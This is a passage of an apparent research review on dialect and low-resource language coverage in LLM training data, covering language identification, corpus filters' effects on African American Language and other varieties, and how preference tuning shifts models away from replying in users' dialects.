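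Even the researchers' own test may overestimate how well classifiers identify languages. Volunteers could not search billions of pages for their languages, so the researchers used three existing classifiers, including GlotLID, to choose pages for them. A variety that those classifiers never recognise was therefore unlikely to be included, and some volunteers had hardly anything to label as a result.

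Cleaning the test data also risked removing text in varieties close to English. The researchers used another program to remove stray English lines, but it misclassified so much Nigerian Pidgin as English that they had to exempt Pidgin from the check. They also exempted Irish, Scottish Gaelic, Shona and Southern Sotho.

Large language models can also identify languages, but those tested did worse. Across 1,351 languages, OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, scored 70.3 and GlotLID scored 90.0, though Bible text again gave GlotLID an advantage. On the 76 widely covered languages, the two scored almost the same. Running a model the size of GPT-5 on billions of pages would also cost far more.

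Volunteers disagreed about the label for 2,137 lines, and in more than half of these cases every label was some kind of Arabic. One person might choose Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, where another chose Egyptian Arabic or simply "Arabic". Spoken varieties of Arabic have no sharp boundaries, and a short line may be correct in several of them. The researchers kept a copy of each disputed line under every label it received, so a classifier that gives one answer per line must get at least one copy wrong. This lowers its Arabic scores for reasons that have little to do with how well it identifies languages.

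### Whether coverage is growing

Open corpora now list far more languages than they did a few years ago. The classifier behind mC4, a 2021 corpus, had 107 labels, while GlotLID, the classifier behind FineWeb2, has about 1,880. *DCAD-2000* (2025) covers more than 2,000 languages. Some of this growth comes from better labeling of existing text, so it doesn't show that people have written more in those languages. Much of FineWeb2's text had been in Common Crawl's archive for years, and GlotLID has labels for languages that earlier classifiers lumped together or discarded. These labels reduce exclusion by letting developers find pages in those languages.

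English's share of Common Crawl fell from 45 per cent in the World Bank's July 2025 figures to 41 per cent in March 2026. This may only mean that the crawler visited different sites, since the languages people write in probably did not change so much in eight months.

Counts of news articles cover a longer period. *Infini-News* (2026) makes searchable about 1.36 billion Common Crawl articles from August 2016 to April 2026. The largest languages, such as English, Spanish and Russian, have steadily had millions of articles a month. Low-resource languages have between ten thousand and a million times fewer, which can mean a few hundred a month or just a handful. Their counts also fluctuate much more. A language with only a few news sites could seem to be collapsing when one closes, or thriving when the crawler finds a new one.

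Researchers also build datasets for particular tasks, such as translation or speech recognition, which catalogues can miss. In *Beyond Catalogue Counts*, Tan and Duan (2026) checked two major catalogues for datasets in the 200 most widely spoken languages. Neither catalogue had any for 118 of the languages, and another 23 had at most one for every ten million speakers. Tan and Duan then searched research papers for datasets in these 141 languages and found 609, covering 53 of the languages. These included 12 for Bavarian and 16 for Nigerian Pidgin, though the catalogues listed none for either.

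Poor record-keeping therefore explains some of the apparent shortage. The search still found no datasets for 88 of the 141 languages, but it relied mainly on papers in English and probably missed some. Tan and Duan also found working public links for only 356 of the 609 datasets, so other people may be unable to use the rest. New releases peaked around 2020 and then declined slightly, perhaps because papers had not yet had time to cite the latest ones.

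### Languages in post-training datasets

Post-training needs much less text than pretraining, so a small team can make a difference. In the Aya project (2024), fluent speakers wrote requests and answers in 65 languages. A larger companion collection covers 114 languages, mostly with translated and reformatted versions of existing datasets.

Such projects have added languages without much changing how the data is divided among them. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, audited nearly 4,000 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024. The text part covers more than 3,700 post-training datasets in 502 languages. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally the text was divided among languages. It is 0 if every language has the same amount and approaches 1 if one language has nearly all of it.

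The number of languages in training datasets rose, with jumps in 2019 and 2023 when a few large multilingual projects appeared. But the balance between languages did not improve significantly after 2013, because most new datasets were still in one language. The balance between language families improved only in text. Organisations in North America and Europe produced 93 per cent of the text, while those in Africa and South America produced less than 0.2 per cent.

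Both trends can be true at once. A collection might have a million examples in English and 1,000 in each of ten other languages, then a few years later have ten million in English and 5,000 in each of 20 others. The other languages together now have ten times as many examples, but their share is still about 1 per cent. A model with 5,000 examples of Guarani has more to learn from than one with 1,000, however much English there is. The share may matter more for which language a model defaults to when uncertain.

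Longpre and colleagues also found that model-generated text was the fastest-growing source. In 2020, the datasets contained less than a thousandth as much model-generated text as encyclopedia text, and by 2024 they contained about a tenth as much. OpenAI's models generated a large part of it. Only 23 per cent of these synthetic datasets included translation, compared with 72 per cent of the others, so their growth may do relatively little for smaller languages.

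The audit covers only public datasets, and the researchers could not tell how often developers use each one. Companies may have private examples in many more languages. *M-GATE* offers a rough indication of where they spend their effort. Its top group is ten languages that, by its account, every major developer gives dedicated post-training. Arabic and Korean are in this group and Czech is not, even though Czech has more web pages than either. So post-training does not simply follow the amount of text online, and a company could decide to invest in Tagalog at any time.

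A dataset that lists a language may not contain good examples in it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examines datasets that teach models to handle dangerous requests, and rates each language in a dataset separately. According to the paper, developers might advertise a dataset as carefully adapted by native speakers when one of its languages was machine-translated in a later release and had a single reviewer. Developers may also report annotator agreement for the whole dataset, which hides a language that nobody checked.

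### New collections and who controls them

Some recent projects try to collect more data from the existing web. For example, *Chitrakshara* searched 95 crawls from 2013 to 2023 for pages in Indian languages and gathered text and images from more than 230 million web addresses, even though these languages make up only about 1 per cent of Common Crawl.

Common Crawl's Web Languages Project asks people to submit addresses of sites in languages other than English, which the crawler uses as starting points. Common Crawl reported in 2025 that 67 people had made 266 contributions and that it had added more than 4,700 addresses. A single address can lead to thousands of pages, so this could help a small language considerably. It would also bypass the classifiers at the stage where they cause much of the damage, because a speaker can point out a site that no program would recognise. The site's pages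 would still have to pass the classifiers later, when developers build a corpus.

Speech collections could matter more for varieties that people rarely write. The audit by Longpre and colleagues includes 95 speech datasets, with about 775,000 hours of recordings in 260 languages from 36 language families. Its text datasets cover nearly twice as many languages but only 21 families. However, 69 per cent of the speech data comes from YouTube, whose terms forbid outsiders to crawl it.

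A dataset's licence also does not determine who owns the text in it. FineWeb2's open licence lets anyone reuse the collection, but in the United States the writer of a web page automatically has copyright in it, and collecting the page does not transfer that right. Longpre and colleagues found non-commercial licences on only 25 per cent of text datasets, but almost all the text was subject to some restriction on commercial use from at least one of its sources. Many of these restrictions came from AI companies, which forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models.

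Site owners can keep Common Crawl's crawler away by adding a short file to their site. Whoever runs the site makes that choice, so if a university has put a village's stories online, the university decides, and the villagers may never hear of it. *CommonLID* credits its annotators as co-authors, although they were labelling pages that other people had written.

### What a language label hides

Every count so far groups all varieties of a language together. *M-GATE* reports that Quechua makes up 0.001 per cent of Common Crawl, or about 20,000 pages in a crawl of two billion. Its test uses Cusco Quechua, and it notes that this variety differs from Ayacucho Quechua and has a separate language code. The page count doesn't distinguish them, so all 20,000 pages could be in one variety and speakers of the other would still appear to have some text.

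The same is true of larger languages. English's 41 per cent includes African American Language, Scottish English and everything else that CLD2 classifies as English. The figure doesn't show the proportion of each, which researchers have had to estimate separately. Distinctions can also be lost when researchers compare classifiers that use different labels. To make such comparisons, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues shortened codes like the one for American English to plain English, and Tan and Duan merged Brazilian Portuguese into Portuguese. Both steps are sensible for comparing languages, but they make it impossible to see how a regional variety fares.

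Page counts for small languages also include some machine translations of English pages, so a rising count may not mean that speakers are writing more.

A corpus can also contain much about a place but little in its languages. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) sorted FineWeb and FineWeb2 by region as well as by language. In the Caribbean, Oceania and Middle Africa, the main languages other than English made up at most 5 per cent of the regional text, and English filled most of the gaps in coverage. In Central America and Central Asia, the regions' own main languages dominated. A model might therefore learn a fair amount about Fiji from English pages while being trained on hardly any Fijian.

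To tell whether a language's small count in a finished corpus reflects scarce text or text removed by a filter, researchers have to compare the corpus before and after filtering. Penedo and colleagues made that possible for FineWeb2 by also releasing the version from before the quality filters.

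## Tests of the filters that choose training text

Filters remove most of a web crawl. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran a sample of Common Crawl through the steps used to build DCLM-Baseline, an English corpus, and about 2 per cent of the text remained. Most of the crawl was in languages other than English, and much of the rest was repetitive or badly formatted. Filters can also remove dialect pages, for reasons that depend on the type of filter.

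### Word block lists

A block list removes any page that contains a banned word. The filter for C4, an English corpus, used a list originally compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting obscenities as people typed. The list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves, so the filter would remove a long interview with a musician who says it once.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without its blocklist. They estimated each page's variety of English with a classifier that other researchers had built from 60 million geolocated tweets and census data on race. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of the pages labelled as African American Language, 32 per cent of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2 per cent of those labelled as White-aligned English.

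Many of the removed pages were harmless. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 removed pages by topic, and only 31 per cent were in groups that were mostly sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers advised developers not to use block lists on web text at all.

The 42 per cent figure may exaggerate the effect on AAL as a whole, because the classifier and the list both respond to individual words. A reclaimed slur makes the classifier more likely to label a page as AAL and also gets the page removed. A page with AAL grammar but no banned words is more likely to pass the filter, but the classifier is also less likely to label it as AAL.

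### Rules about length, repetition and common words

Other filters use counts to remove pages that are very short, full of symbols or highly repetitive. Developers choose the thresholds by hand or, as in FineWeb2, derive them largely from Wikipedia. One rule that Mohri and colleagues tested keeps a page only if these words occur at least twice in total: "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". The rule is meant to remove lists and gibberish, and it kept about half of the text in their sample.

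The Naija sentence "Na wund di two pesin get for di moto" contains none of the eight words, because Naija writes "the" as *di*. A short post in Naija could therefore fail the rule, although a long one would probably contain "and" or "to". AAL uses "the" and "and" as Standard English does, so this rule should hardly affect it. Rules against repetition catch spam, but they can also catch songs and folk tales with a refrain. People may be more likely to use dialect for these than for a tax guide.

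In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested 19 such rules from Gopher, an early DeepMind model, on 10.3 million websites whose owners described themselves on an "about" page. Removal rates varied widely by topic. The rules removed 47 per cent of pages from sites about women's fashion, many of which were little more than product lists, and 19 per cent from sites about law. Rates varied much less by location, from 26 per cent for Northern Europe to 31 per cent for Eastern Asia.

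The study did not identify dialects or the owners' race. It also included only pages that a classifier had accepted as English, so its results exclude any creole pages the classifier rejected.

### Classifiers that compare pages with reference text

To filter a web crawl with a classifier, developers choose a reference set, such as Wikipedia articles and books, and a random sample of the crawl. The classifier learns which features distinguish the two, then scores every page in the crawl. The developers keep the highest-scoring pages, often the top tenth.

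Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that a perfect classifier of this kind would assign:

score = frequency in the reference set ÷ (frequency in the reference set + frequency in the crawl)

Suppose pages like the Bavarian club's make up one in 100,000 reference texts and one in 10,000 crawled pages. They would score 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 0.09, however well they explained their subject. If they made up the same share of the reference set as of the crawl, they would score 0.5.

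Some developers deliberately treat informal writing as a sign of low quality. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) used encyclopedia text and example chatbot answers, among other sources, as good text and random web pages as bad text. They assumed that the random pages were mostly "boilerplate, informal prose, or noise", and that grammatical coherence was one mark of quality. Their filter raised average test scores from 40.2 to 42.4 per cent in Chinese and from 36.4 to 38.6 per cent in Spanish.

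Experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues suggest that such improvements don't depend on finding text that resembles the reference set. As they filtered more strictly, their models usually did better on a science test but often became worse at predicting the reference texts. The researchers conclude that these filters work mainly by removing noise. If so, developers could perhaps add good dialect writing to the reference set and lose little of the benefit, though the researchers did not test this.

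#### What the school newspaper study measured

OpenAI used a classifier like this to choose web pages for its 2020 model, GPT-3. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers (*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, 2022). Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher on average.

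The differences were modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in a school's average score, and all the school and neighbourhood characteristics combined explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. Topic had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Pieces containing "I", "we" or "you" scored about five points lower than those without, which could matter for dialect because people often write in dialect about themselves or to friends.

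Lucy and colleagues cite this study for the claim that filters can disfavour writing by minoritised people. The study does not show whether filters disfavour dialect, because Gururangan and colleagues did not measure any dialect features, and pupils in a poor rural county may write their newspaper in the same Standard English as pupils in a rich suburb. They also did not adjust the comparison between schools for topic or length, so some rural schools may have scored lower because they published more short notices about school events.

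The study is better evidence that the filter applies a narrow standard of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same, and Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry tended to score lower than fan fiction.

### Scores for educational value

A newer method uses a language model to judge pages. To make FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered part of FineWeb, developers had Meta's Llama 3 rate a sample of pages for educational value. They then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate those ratings, because running a large model on billions of pages would cost too much.

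In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) used the same procedure for German and added ratings for coherence and information value. They told the model that a fully coherent page "consists of complete sentences and logical paragraphs" and that personal experiences "without solid foundations" are not valuable information.

Dialect writing could lose points for both its grammar and its content. A model that applies Standard English grammar might classify the AAL sentence "Sue singing" as a fragment. A model might also give a Bavarian grandmother's memories of a village custom a low score because they are personal experience. Those memories could score just as low in Standard German, so a low score would not necessarily be due to the dialect.

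Developers can also apply English quality standards to other languages. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, translated about five million pages from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with existing English filters. They trained a small network to predict those scores from the original pages, and kept the top 10 per cent of pages in each language. Models trained on the result did no worse on tests of regional and cultural knowledge, but the paper doesn't report results for dialects.

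When a filter ranks pages within each language, the language label affects which pages it keeps. If Bavarian pages have their own label, the filter keeps the best tenth of them even if they all score poorly. But if the language classifier has labelled them as German, they have to score in the top tenth of all German pages, including newspapers.

### African American Language in twelve corpora

The most detailed study of a single variety is *Data Caricatures* (March 2025), by Nicholas Deas, Blake Vente and colleagues. They searched 12 open, mostly English corpora for AAL, using the same tweet-based classifier as Dodge and colleagues. They examined samples of the four largest corpora. The table shows ten of the results, including C4 with and without its block list.

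| Corpus | Share of documents labelled AAL (%) | Documents per million |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18 | 1,800 |
| Dolma | 0.12 | 1,200 |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12 | 1,200 |
| C4 without its block list | 0.11 | 1,100 |
| The Pile | 0.08 | 800 |
| C4 | 0.07 | 700 |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03 | 300 |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01 | 100 |
| RedPajama | 0.007 | 70 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009 | 9 |

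RedPajama-v2, which its builders filtered relatively lightly, has the largest share, though with a wide margin of error (±0.09 percentage points). FineWeb-Edu has the smallest. The researchers included it as a baseline because they expected educational text to contain very little everyday language.

Deas and colleagues describe AAL as underrepresented compared with US demographics. But even an unfiltered corpus would contain a smaller share of AAL than the population figures suggest, because not all African Americans speak AAL, many AAL speakers write in Standard English, and people all over the world write English web pages. Comparing a corpus before and after filtering is more informative. C4's block list, for example, removed 37 per cent of AAL documents, compared with about 8 per cent of the corpus as a whole.

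#### How far to trust the labels

Three AAL speakers with a background in linguistics or computational linguistics checked 1,054 of the C4 texts. They generally agreed about which texts had features of AAL, but they often disagreed with the classifier. Where the classifier gave a probability of 50 to 60 per cent that a text was AAL, they found AAL features in 45 per cent of the texts. Where it gave a probability above 90 per cent, they found AAL features in only 23 per cent. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which resemble AAL tweets in vocabulary but have no AAL grammar.

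The classifier also confuses varieties. For instance, it labelled some Hawaiian Creole text as AAL. A song lyric that the researchers give as an example from C4 includes the words "Catch am, catch am!", which look like Nigerian Pidgin, where *am* means "him" or "it". The classifier can also miss a few AAL sentences in a mostly standard page. The shares in the table could therefore be too high or too low.

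#### Thirteen of sixteen filters

The researchers next took web pages from RedPajama-v2 that the classifier had labelled as either AAL or White Mainstream English with a probability of at least 80 per cent. They scored equal numbers of pages from each group with 16 automated filters, including language classifiers, a toxicity classifier, comparisons with reference text and ratings by language models. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAL pages lower scores on average, so these filters are more likely to remove AAL pages.

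Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, which is surprising given how formal Wikipedia is. This may be because many of the supposed AAL pages were about musicians, whom Wikipedia covers at length. Other filters built on Wikipedia were among the 13, and RedPajama, whose builders also used a Wikipedia-based classifier, has one of the smallest shares of AAL. So the exceptions don't show that Wikipedia is a safe choice of reference text.

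The count of 13 is weaker evidence about dialect than it appears. The test used pages with probabilities of 80 per cent or more, the range in which annotators had found AAL features in less than a third of the C4 texts. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many filters may have been marking down lists of keywords rather than AAL. The researchers also did not match the two groups by topic, and the AAL pages were about a third shorter on average. They compared average scores and did not measure how many pages each filter would remove at the cutoff developers use.

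A second experiment used tweets, hip hop lyrics and transcripts of conversations, which are more reliable examples of AAL. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations higher than the tweets and lyrics. The experiment had no Standard English conversations for comparison, so it shows which kinds of AAL the filters favour but not how they treat AAL in general.

#### What the surviving text is like

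A corpus can contain AAL and still misrepresent how people speak it. Between 12 and 15 per cent of the AAL documents in the two versions of C4 shared at least one run of eight tokens with a hip hop lyric. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but a model that learned AAL mainly from them would have a distorted representation of everyday speech, such as asking for help with a form. The true share of documents containing lyrics could be higher, because the method misses respelled lyrics, or lower, because eight tokens can match by chance.

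The annotators thought that 51 per cent of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these texts did not seem to have a human author. The others included forum posts with exaggerated slang and company accounts imitating AAL, one of which told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below."

The annotators also judged about 29 per cent of the AAL texts in C4 inappropriate for a model to generate and about 25 per cent likely to reinforce stereotypes. These two figures are much less certain, because the annotators hardly agreed on which texts were inappropriate and not at all on which were stereotypical. The block list had removed some offensive text, as intended, but writers can get past it by replacing letters with asterisks or changing the spelling.

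The list also changed the mix of AAL features in the corpus. Omitting a form of "be", as in "he running", was the most frequent feature before filtering and much less prominent afterwards. A model trained on C4 would therefore learn from fewer examples of one of the most common patterns in everyday AAL.

### Whether sources matter more than filters

Deas and colleagues suggest that the amount of AAL in a corpus may depend more on its sources than on its filters. Most filters scored transcripts of natural conversation relatively well, but few such transcripts are online. In C4, only 5 per cent of the AAL texts came from sites on a list of about 99,000 popular websites, and most of those were entertainment sites.

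The corpora partly support this. Even in lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, only about one document in 550 is labeled AAL, so much of the scarcity probably exists before strict filtering begins. Recording and transcribing conversations, with the speakers' consent, would therefore add more AAL than improving the filters could.

Strict filtering can still remove most of the AAL in a dataset. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb filtered for educational value, and AAL's share of the text is only about a thirtieth of what it is in FineWeb. Some of this drop must be due to subject matter, because song lyrics and celebrity gossip would score low on educational value in any variety. To measure the effect of dialect alone, researchers would need to run the filter on the same page written in both AAL and Standard American English.

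### Whether filtering is worth the loss

Developers filter training text because it usually produces better models for the same amount of computing. Aynetdinov and colleagues tested this on German in April 2026. They started with the 496 million German pages in FineWeb2 and trained models with 350 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers). They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, repeating text when a filter left too little. The table shows average scores across six tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

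| Training text | Share of pages kept (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 26 | 34.4 |
| Coherent pages | 61 | 36.5 |
| Informative pages | 9 | 38.0 |
| Educational pages | 6 | 38.6 |
| Pages that passed all three filters | 5 | 39.2 |
| Aleph Alpha's selection | 14 | 33.1 |

The strictest filter improved the score by about five points, even though the model was trained on the same pages between three and four times. The advantage was slightly larger with a one-billion-parameter model. The coherence filter alone produced more than two of those five points and kept 61 per cent of the pages. A developer who wanted to keep more dialect could use only that filter and still get much of the benefit, provided that it did not itself reject dialect.

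The last row comes from a separate project by the company Aleph Alpha, which had sorted pages by grammar and style. In this case, the model trained on the selected pages did worse than one trained on a random sample. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models that did the sorting. The selected documents were also much shorter.

Other studies also found benefits from filtering. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) found that filtered Romanian text was better than unfiltered text for further training an existing model. In English and French, *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy was 6 per cent higher with the highest-quality text than with the lowest.

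#### The case for keeping everything

In May 2026, Mohri and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they asked which text produces the best model if computing power is unlimited. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions and trained models of various sizes on each, over many passes. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best with the unfiltered sample, most of which was not in English.

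Larger models could learn something from damaged text. When the researchers added extra pages with the words in random order, some models improved. In a scrambled page about France, "France" still appears near "Paris". Random strings of letters did little harm to large models. The researchers suggest that a large enough model can learn to keep unhelpful text from interfering with what it learns from the rest, while a small one lacks the capacity.

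Their results are compatible with the German ones because the two studies limited different things. Aynetdinov and colleagues had plenty of text but a fixed amount of training, so every poor page took the place of a better one. Mohri and colleagues kept training on a fixed amount of text, so removing pages eventually left the model with less to learn from.

For now, most developers of large English models are closer to the German situation. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would overtake training on one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the estimate they cite for the largest training runs.

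Neither study tested its models on dialect. The German tests were English tests translated into Standard German. Mohri and colleagues mainly measured how well their models predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of machine-written articles. All three are mostly standard English, and C4's builders had already applied the block list. So a filter that made a model much worse at AAL or Bavarian might not have changed either study's results.

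The reasoning of Mohri and colleagues may still apply to dialects. A variety with a few thousand pages online has very little text relative to the computing power available to train on it, and they found that filtering did harm in that situation. Developers could keep all of those pages at almost no cost. The evidence on smaller languages is mixed, however. Filtering helped with Swahili and Telugu in the FineWeb2 tests, and Aynetdinov and colleagues warn that languages with less text than German may involve different trade-offs.

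## Experiments on instruction tuning and preference tuning

A chatbot may answer everyone in Standard English because it learned little else in pretraining, or because post-training steered it away from varieties it can write. Researchers can distinguish these causes by comparing a model's responses to the same requests before and after each stage of training. Companies rarely release intermediate versions of their models, so most of these experiments use small open models, such as the OLMo and Tülu series from the Allen Institute for AI.

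### How preference tuning works

Many developers use a method called direct preference optimisation, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. The developers keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage, and the training program compares the two versions:

margin = log [P(preferred) ÷ P₀(preferred)] − log [P(rejected) ÷ P₀(rejected)]

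P is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, and P₀ is the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. In words, the margin is how much more likely the preferred answer has become, minus how much more likely the rejected answer has become. The program adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss, which shrinks as the margin grows:

loss = −log [1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × margin))]

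The developers choose β, a positive number. With a larger β, a smaller margin is enough to bring the loss close to zero.

Suppose both answers start with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the preferred answer has a probability of 0.8 in 1,000 and the rejected one 0.2 in 1,000. The margin is now log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.39, and with β set to 1 the loss is 0.22. The loss has improved even though the preferred answer is less likely than before. The probability that both answers lost has gone to other answers, which no rater compared.

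If raters usually prefer tidy, formal answers, the model will become tidier and more formal in general. It may stop using dialect as a result, even though the formula has no term for dialect and even if no rater saw any.

### How replies change from stage to stage

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, followed ten lineages of open models through post-training. A lineage is a series of versions of one model, each released after a different stage. They wrote 287 requests and used software to convert each into six varieties: British English, Australian English, AAL, Appalachian English, Nigerian Pidgin and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. In one AAL request, the user mentions a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies" and asks whether "y'all" have any tips. The Standard American English version has "keeps" and "you". The two requests mean the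 same thing, so a consistent difference between the replies would come from the dialect.

To measure that difference, the researchers used a convergence ratio:

convergence ratio = (features in replies to dialect requests − features in replies to standard requests) ÷ (features in dialect requests − features in standard requests)

A ratio of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means the replies don't differ. Suppose the British requests contain four British spellings per 100 words and the American ones none. If the replies contain 0.7 and 0.1 British spellings per 100 words, the ratio is (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ (4 − 0) = 0.15. For AAL, the researchers measured how often a dialect feature appeared in the places where it could occur. They ignored wording that a reply copied from the request.

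The table shows the results for OLMo-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. The base model is the version fresh from pretraining.

| Version of OLMo-2-7B | British spelling | AAL | Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, continuing the user's text | 0.136 | 0.022 | 0.051 |
| Base model, with a prompt describing a chat with an assistant | 0.171 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.120 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
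| After preference tuning | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The score for matching British spelling fell from 0.171 to 0.058, and both stages contributed to the drop. Reinforcement learning afterwards barely changed it, leaving it at 0.060. The AAL score had much less room to fall, since the base model reached only 0.022.

The base model, which had no post-training, saw its AAL score drop from 0.022 to 0.001 when its prompt introduced the text as a conversation with "a helpful assistant". A plausible reason is that helpful assistants in the pretraining corpus write Standard English and the base model imitates them. If so, some of the standardised output that people attribute to post-training comes from the pretraining corpus.

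The contribution of instruction tuning is also hard to isolate, because it changes how people prompt the model. With the chat formatting that later versions use, the base OLMo-2-7B scored 0.413 on matching informal writing, and instruction tuning seemed to reduce this to 0.039. With the assistant prompt, the base model scored only 0.023, so there was no collapse. Kou and colleagues tried three ways of prompting the base model in each of six lineages. Matching of British spelling fell at instruction tuning under all three prompting methods in only three lineages, and matching of informal writing did so in only three as well.

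The effect of preference tuning is easier to isolate, because the prompt format stays the same before and after it. Models in all ten lineages matched informal writing less after this stage, and models in nine matched British spelling less. The models still replied more formally to formal requests, but they answered informal ones in roughly their usual style.

#### Whether base models really ignore AAL

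The base model's low AAL score may partly reflect how Kou and colleagues made their requests. When they instead used 225 real AAL tweets and human translations into Standard English, the base OLMo-2-7B scored 0.150 with the chat formatting and 0.080 when it simply continued the text. After preference tuning, it scored 0.009. On this evidence, the base model adapted to real AAL about as much as to British spelling, and post-training removed nearly all of that adaptation.

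The assistant prompt again produced a score near zero, and other models adapted less. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the decline only if it appeared with every prompting method, and it did in one of the four model lineages they could check. So it's unclear how much AAL the base models would have used without post-training.

The scores also leave out some of the most common features of AAL. The software could not reliably detect a missing form of "be", as in "he running", or a missing "-s", as in "who keep dragging me", so the researchers excluded both. They counted features such as "ain't", "y'all" and multiple negation, which means a reply that used only the excluded features would score zero.

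#### Company chatbots and Nigerian Pidgin

On 2 October 2026, Kou and colleagues sent 100 of the requests to five company chatbots. None scored above 0.009 for AAL, but all five answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin. For Pidgin, GPT-5.3 scored 0.116, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.148 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.189, while the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.5 scored 0.385 and 0.502. None of the open models scored above 0.07 after post-training.

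Post-training therefore doesn't have to remove a stigmatised variety. The companies don't publish enough about their training to explain the difference between Pidgin and AAL. Perhaps their chatbots treat Pidgin as a separate language and answer in it, as they would answer French in French, but treat AAL as English with unusual grammar. The score also can't show which kind of Pidgin the chatbots wrote, because it counts words such as *dey* and *na*, which don't easily separate the BBC's variety from Naija.

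### What models can write when asked

Kou and colleagues also told the models that the user was writing in African American English and asked them to reply in the same variety. Even after preference tuning, OLMo-2-7B then produced features of the variety at 0.567 of the rate found in real African American English text, compared with 0.009 by default. Tülu-3-8B reached 0.588 and OLMo-3-7B reached 0.411. The rate for Singlish was lower, at 0.288 for OLMo-2-7B.

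So exclusion from the corpus can't fully explain why these models answer in Standard English. They learned a good deal of AAL from the text that passed the filters, and they kept much of that ability after post-training. But the figures measure how often features appear, and a reply could contain plenty of them and still sound like a caricature. In the earlier study by Smith's co-authors, native speakers often disliked ChatGPT's imitations of their varieties.

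OLMo-2-7B rarely produces AAL unless the user asks for it by name. When the researchers told the model only to match the user's style, its AAL score rose from 0.001 to 0.003. The same instruction raised its score for matching British spelling from 0.058 to 0.104.

#### How little dialect the preference data contains

The data gives little sign that raters taught the models to avoid dialect by rejecting it. In the preference data for OLMo-2-7B, the researchers' software found AAL or Singlish grammar in 0.81 per cent of the requests. That figure is probably too high, because when experts checked 18 requests that the software had flagged in a separate collection of real chatbot conversations, they found dialect in only three.

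When a request seemed to contain AAL, the preferred and rejected replies usually had the same amount of it, and raters had almost no dialect to reject. This fits the idea that models lose dialect as a side effect of learning a general style. It also means that removing biased ratings of dialect from the data would probably change very little.

### A preference that the replies do not show

Two models could both answer everyone in Standard English while differing in how close they are to doing something else. To look for such differences, Kou and colleagues took pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in the standard. They then measured how preference tuning had changed the probability of each:

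matching bonus = (change for the matching reply − change for the standard reply, when the user writes in the variety) − (the same difference, when the user writes in Standard American English)

In the example of the sister who "keep dragging" the user to the movies, suppose that preference tuning lowers the log-probability per token of the reply with "keep" by 0.05 and of the one with "keeps" by 0.02 when the request is in AAL, a difference of −0.03. When the request is in standard English, it lowers them by 0.04 and 0.03, a difference of −0.01. The bonus is the first difference minus the second, or −0.02, so the training has made the model less inclined to reply in AAL, especially when the user writes in AAL.

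On OLMo-2-7B, the actual bonus was −0.018 for AAL and 0.002 for British spelling. The AAL bonus was negative in nine of the ten lineages. After adjusting for the length of each reply and how likely it was beforehand, the researchers found that preference tuning favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAL and Singlish in all ten lineages. The average difference was 0.020, or about 2 per cent per token, which compounds to a factor of about 2.7 over a 50-token reply.

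Kou and colleagues interpret this as a hidden preference for prestigious varieties, but the result depends heavily on the adjustment. Without it, the result reversed in OLMo-2-32B, and the average over all ten lineages was barely above zero. The researchers also added this test after registering their analysis plan. The test they originally planned gave results in the same direction in nine lineages but was conclusive in only two.

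Even if the difference is real, prestige may not be the cause. The British and Australian replies differ from the standard in spelling, while the AAL replies differ in grammar. Changing "color" to "colour" might be easier for a model than changing its verb grammar, regardless of the variety's prestige. Comparing British spelling with a stigmatised spelling, or AAL grammar with a prestigious regional grammar, would separate these explanations.

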